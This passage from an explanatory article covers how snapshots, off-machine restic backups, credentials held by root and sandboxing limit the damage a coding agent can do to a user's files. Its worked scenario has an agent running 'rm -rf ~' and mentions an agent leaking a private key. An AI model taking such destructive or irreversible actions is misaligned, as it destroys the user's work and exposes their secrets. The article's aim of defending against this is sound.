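Access control protects snapshots and backups much better than it protects the thesis itself. Neither Anna's word processor nor her agent ever needs to change last night's backup, so a rule can deny both of them access without interfering with their work.

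### Backups and their credentials

Snapshots share a disk with the original files. Arch Linux's Btrfs manual states that "a snapshot is not a backup", because a damaged block is damaged in both the snapshot and the original. A failed disk, or a `dd` command run on the wrong device, can destroy every snapshot along with the files. Anna therefore needs another copy on a separate device, preferably attached to a different computer.

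AkitaOnRails has a script that runs the backup program restic every night at 03:00 and sends the data to a storage device on the home network. The script keeps seven daily backups, four weekly, six monthly and one yearly. If an agent empties a file on Monday and Anna doesn't open it until Thursday, Time Machine's local snapshots from before the mistake are gone and the newest backups contain the empty file, so she needs an older one.

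The post says that the agent can't reach the backup, but the instructions mount the storage device at `/mnt/nas`. If the agent has write permission there, `rm` can delete the backup like any other folder. A whole-disk deletion would probably reach it too. The same script makes new backups and removes old ones, so anyone who can use its credentials can do both.

Anna can hold her backup credentials more safely in several ways:

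- **Let the system run the backup.** Only root should be able to read the password or key. Snapper can send snapshots to another machine on a timer, using a configuration in `/etc`, according to ManKier's *snapper-backup-configs*. The agent then can't use the credentials unless it has `sudo`.
- **Disconnect the storage between backups.** This protects the backup from a deletion that starts at the top of the file tree, even with root's rights.
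- **Let the other machine control deletion.** Anna's laptop gets a credential that can add backups but not remove or overwrite them, and the backup machine removes old ones itself. An agent that became root on the laptop could still stop future backups, but it couldn't delete the existing ones.

The same principle applies to cloud services, where a token that can delete a volume shouldn't also be able to delete its backups.

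### A home deletion at 15:00

Anna starts work at 09:00 and edits her thesis and her project, which is in her home directory. The computer makes a snapshot every hour and a backup at 03:00. Just before the 15:00 snapshot, her agent runs the command from the December 2025 accident. The newest snapshot is from 14:00.

The table shows what she loses for good. The sandbox in the last column permits writing only in the project.

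| Copies she still has | Without a sandbox | With a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | All her personal files | The whole project |
| Nightly backup only | Six hours of work on the thesis and the project | Six hours of work on the project |
| Hourly snapshots, with or without the backup | One hour of work on the thesis and the project | One hour of work on the project |

The sandbox reduces how many files the agent can damage, and the copies reduce how much work Anna loses from each file. If the agent also deletes the snapshots, she loses six hours of work instead of one. If it reaches a mounted backup too, she loses everything in the first column and her project in the second.

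In the sandbox, `rm -rf ~` still damages the project because the project is under the home directory. AkitaOnRails overlooks this when it says that the command, run in a sandbox with a temporary home directory, deletes only files that would vanish anyway. The example project is in `~/Projects`, where the sandbox mounts the real folder. If Anna kept her project outside her home directory, the sandbox would prevent any loss from this command.

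With YoloFS, she would lose nothing if she or the agent noticed the deletion before she committed the session. She would still need the backup in case the disk failed.

### What no undo repairs

If the agent sends a private key to the wrong server, restoring the laptop's files doesn't make the key secret again. Encrypting or deleting Anna's local copy wouldn't help either, because somebody else may already have the key. She has to revoke it and create a new one.

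An email, a payment or a change to another company's database also remains in effect after she restores her files. Zhuang and colleagues say AgentRewind cannot reverse network requests or calls to outside services. The recipient can sometimes undo the action, depending on its own safeguards. Railway, for example, can now restore a volume for up to 48 hours after it is deleted.

Restoring only the local side can create a new problem. An agent might change the structure of a remote database and then return the project to an earlier snapshot. The old code would then be using a database with the new structure, and could fail or write incorrect data. For actions like these, Anna has to restrict the agent's credentials or hold the request before it leaves her computer.
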